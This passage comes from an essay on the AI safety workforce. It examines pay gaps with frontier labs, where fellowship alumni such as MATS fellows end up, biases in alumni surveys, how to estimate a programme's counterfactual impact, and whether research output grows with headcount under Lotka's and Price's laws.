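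AI agents may also change what the field needs. People MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They said senior engineers get more from AI tools because they notice bad code, while juniors often accept it. If so, agents could worsen the shortage of experienced people even while doing more of the research. Organisations might also hire fewer juniors, who would then have fewer chances to become senior. MATS said it hadn't formally checked whether its 2024 predictions about hiring had come true, so these forecasts deserve some caution.

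Organisations could avoid some of these limits by buying work from outside companies, but Schons and colleagues tested eight such companies and recommended only three without conditions.

### Pay

Capabilities teams can offer far more money than most safety organisations. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts annual pay at about $50,000 for an AI postdoc, around $1 million for a typical researcher at a frontier laboratory and over $30 million for a few stars. The top figure comes from news reports, so it may include offers that were not paid in full. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

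By comparison, MATS (2026) pays fellows $5,000 a month and gives them $8,000 a month for compute, plus housing, meals and travel. One $1.5 million bonus would cover the stipends and compute of 50 fellows on its ten-week programme. Fellows who finish the programme should earn a salary higher than this stipend.

Low pay probably doesn't limit the number of beginners. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Low pay is more likely to limit the number of experienced researchers and managers, who have better offers elsewhere and are the people the field lacks. If a charity paid $250,000 and a laboratory paid $1 million, matching the laboratory's pay for 100 senior people would cost an extra $75 million a year. A field that receives hundreds of millions of dollars could afford this, but it would use up a large part of the money.

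Pay differs more between employers than between safety and capabilities work. A safety researcher who leaves a charity for a frontier laboratory's safety team may earn several times as much for similar work. The charity then has one fewer supervisor, although the field as a whole has lost nobody. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, argue that scientific institutions should build collaborative teams with a clear mission instead of trying to compete on pay for star researchers. That is sensible advice for safety charities, which would be outbid anyway.

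### Where fellows go

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% have founded an organisation in the field. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that a similar share of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, worked on AI safety. Clay also estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier laboratories outside their safety teams. This suggests the fellowships mostly don't train people for capabilities work, although some of those 30 may have brought skills they learned as fellows.

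Clay acknowledged that he judged by eye whether someone worked in AI safety, without a formal definition, and that he could include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has left the field has less reason to mention it. Clay also found that 11% of alumni had done another fellowship afterwards. If he counted some of them as working in AI safety, part of the 80% would still have been in training.

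Surveys of alumni have a similar problem. MATS (2026) warns that successful alumni are more likely to answer its survey, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound on the program's impact. Thomas-Walters gives a response rate of 46% for another MATS survey. If 80% of the people who answered such a survey worked in AI safety, the true share of alumni could be from 37%, if none of the others did, to 91%, if all of them did.

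The field's growth rate is a simpler reason to doubt that 80% applies to every programme. If 80% of this year's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows stayed in AI safety, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people, enough to double the 1,600 it had in 2025. But at 26% to 44% growth, a field of that size adds only about 400 to 700 people a year. Replacing people who leave would create more openings, but probably not another thousand. Either the share who stay is much lower for newer, shorter programmes, or many fellows go into further training, degrees and jobs that counts of organisations' staff miss.

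Even a reliable figure wouldn't show how many people a fellowship adds to the field. A fellow adds to the total only if they wouldn't have entered the field anyway and their employer couldn't have found someone equally good. If 100 fellows get safety jobs, but 50 would have entered the field without the programme and employers could have filled 25 of the other 50 jobs equally well, the programme has added 25 people.

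None of the 17 talent programmes that Thomas-Walters examined had published a comparison with people it rejected. In an earlier survey, 78% of MATS alumni with a publication said it "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. The 78% combines two different answers, and people may overestimate how much a programme they enjoyed helped them. MATS also found that 10% thought the programme had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

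She proposes comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, who were probably about as good. MATS, for example, made 126 offers and had 63 people on its waiting list. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second later worked in AI safety, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. If the second figure were 70%, the groups would be too small to rule out chance, so several programmes would have to combine their data. Any difference would also need careful interpretation, because the mentors had reasons for ranking the people with offers higher.

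Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main purpose is to get people into AI safety careers as quickly as possible, including some who would have got there anyway. That is a fair goal when time is short, but MATS would need to show how many months its fellows save, which a placement rate doesn't measure. He also thought that choosing fellows at random from the best applicants would sacrifice too much, because every cohort matters. Comparing applicants from past years wouldn't have this drawback.

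### Does output grow with headcount?

If the field doubled, would it produce twice as much research? In 2022 McAleese tried to answer this with Lotka's law, which describes how unevenly authors share the papers in a field:

Y = C ÷ Xⁿ

Y is the number of authors who have written X papers, C is the number who have written exactly one, and n is a constant, usually about 2. A higher n means fewer authors write many papers. McAleese fitted the law to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum and got C = 80 and n = 2.3.

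| Posts per author | Authors, C = 80 | Posts, C = 80 | Authors, C = 160 | Posts, C = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 65 |
| 3 | 6 | 19 | 13 | 38 |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 26 |

Multiplying the number of authors in each row by their posts and adding the rows gives the total:

total posts = C × (1 + 2¹⁻ⁿ + 3¹⁻ⁿ + 4¹⁻ⁿ + …)

The sum in brackets depends only on n and the number of rows in the table. If both stay the same, doubling C doubles every row and therefore the total. McAleese concluded that the field's output grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

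The calculation is correct, but it assumes its conclusion by keeping n fixed, which means that newcomers have the same mix of prolific and occasional authors as the people already there. If newcomers wrote half as many posts each on average, doubling the number of authors would increase the total by only 50%. We can't use Lotka's law to determine which is more likely, because it describes how output is divided among a field's authors at one time, not what happens when people join.

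McAleese first used Price's law, which says that the square root of the number of contributors produces half of the work. In a field of 400 people, 20 would produce half, and in a field of 800, about 28 would. If each of those people produced as much as before, doubling the field would increase total output by only 41%. He switched to Lotka's law after a reader recommended it as more accurate. The two laws give different answers mainly because the calculations hold different things constant.

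Newcomers also take up senior researchers' time, so output can grow more slowly than the number of researchers. Suppose a senior researcher supervises four juniors and spends half a day a week on each, which is two days out of five. If each junior produces 30% as much as the senior would working alone, the five together produce 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 times as much as the senior did before. The extra work may still be well worth having, especially if the juniors later become senior themselves.

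The number of posts doesn't measure progress, because two groups may publish the same idea and one good paper may be worth more than fifty others. McAleese thought more people would help most if they could divide large problems into parts and work on them separately. He added that a bigger field should have more exceptional researchers, which matters if a few people make most of the important discoveries. But some problems may need one person's idea before anyone else can help. If returns are logarithmic, progress grows far more slowly than the number of papers.
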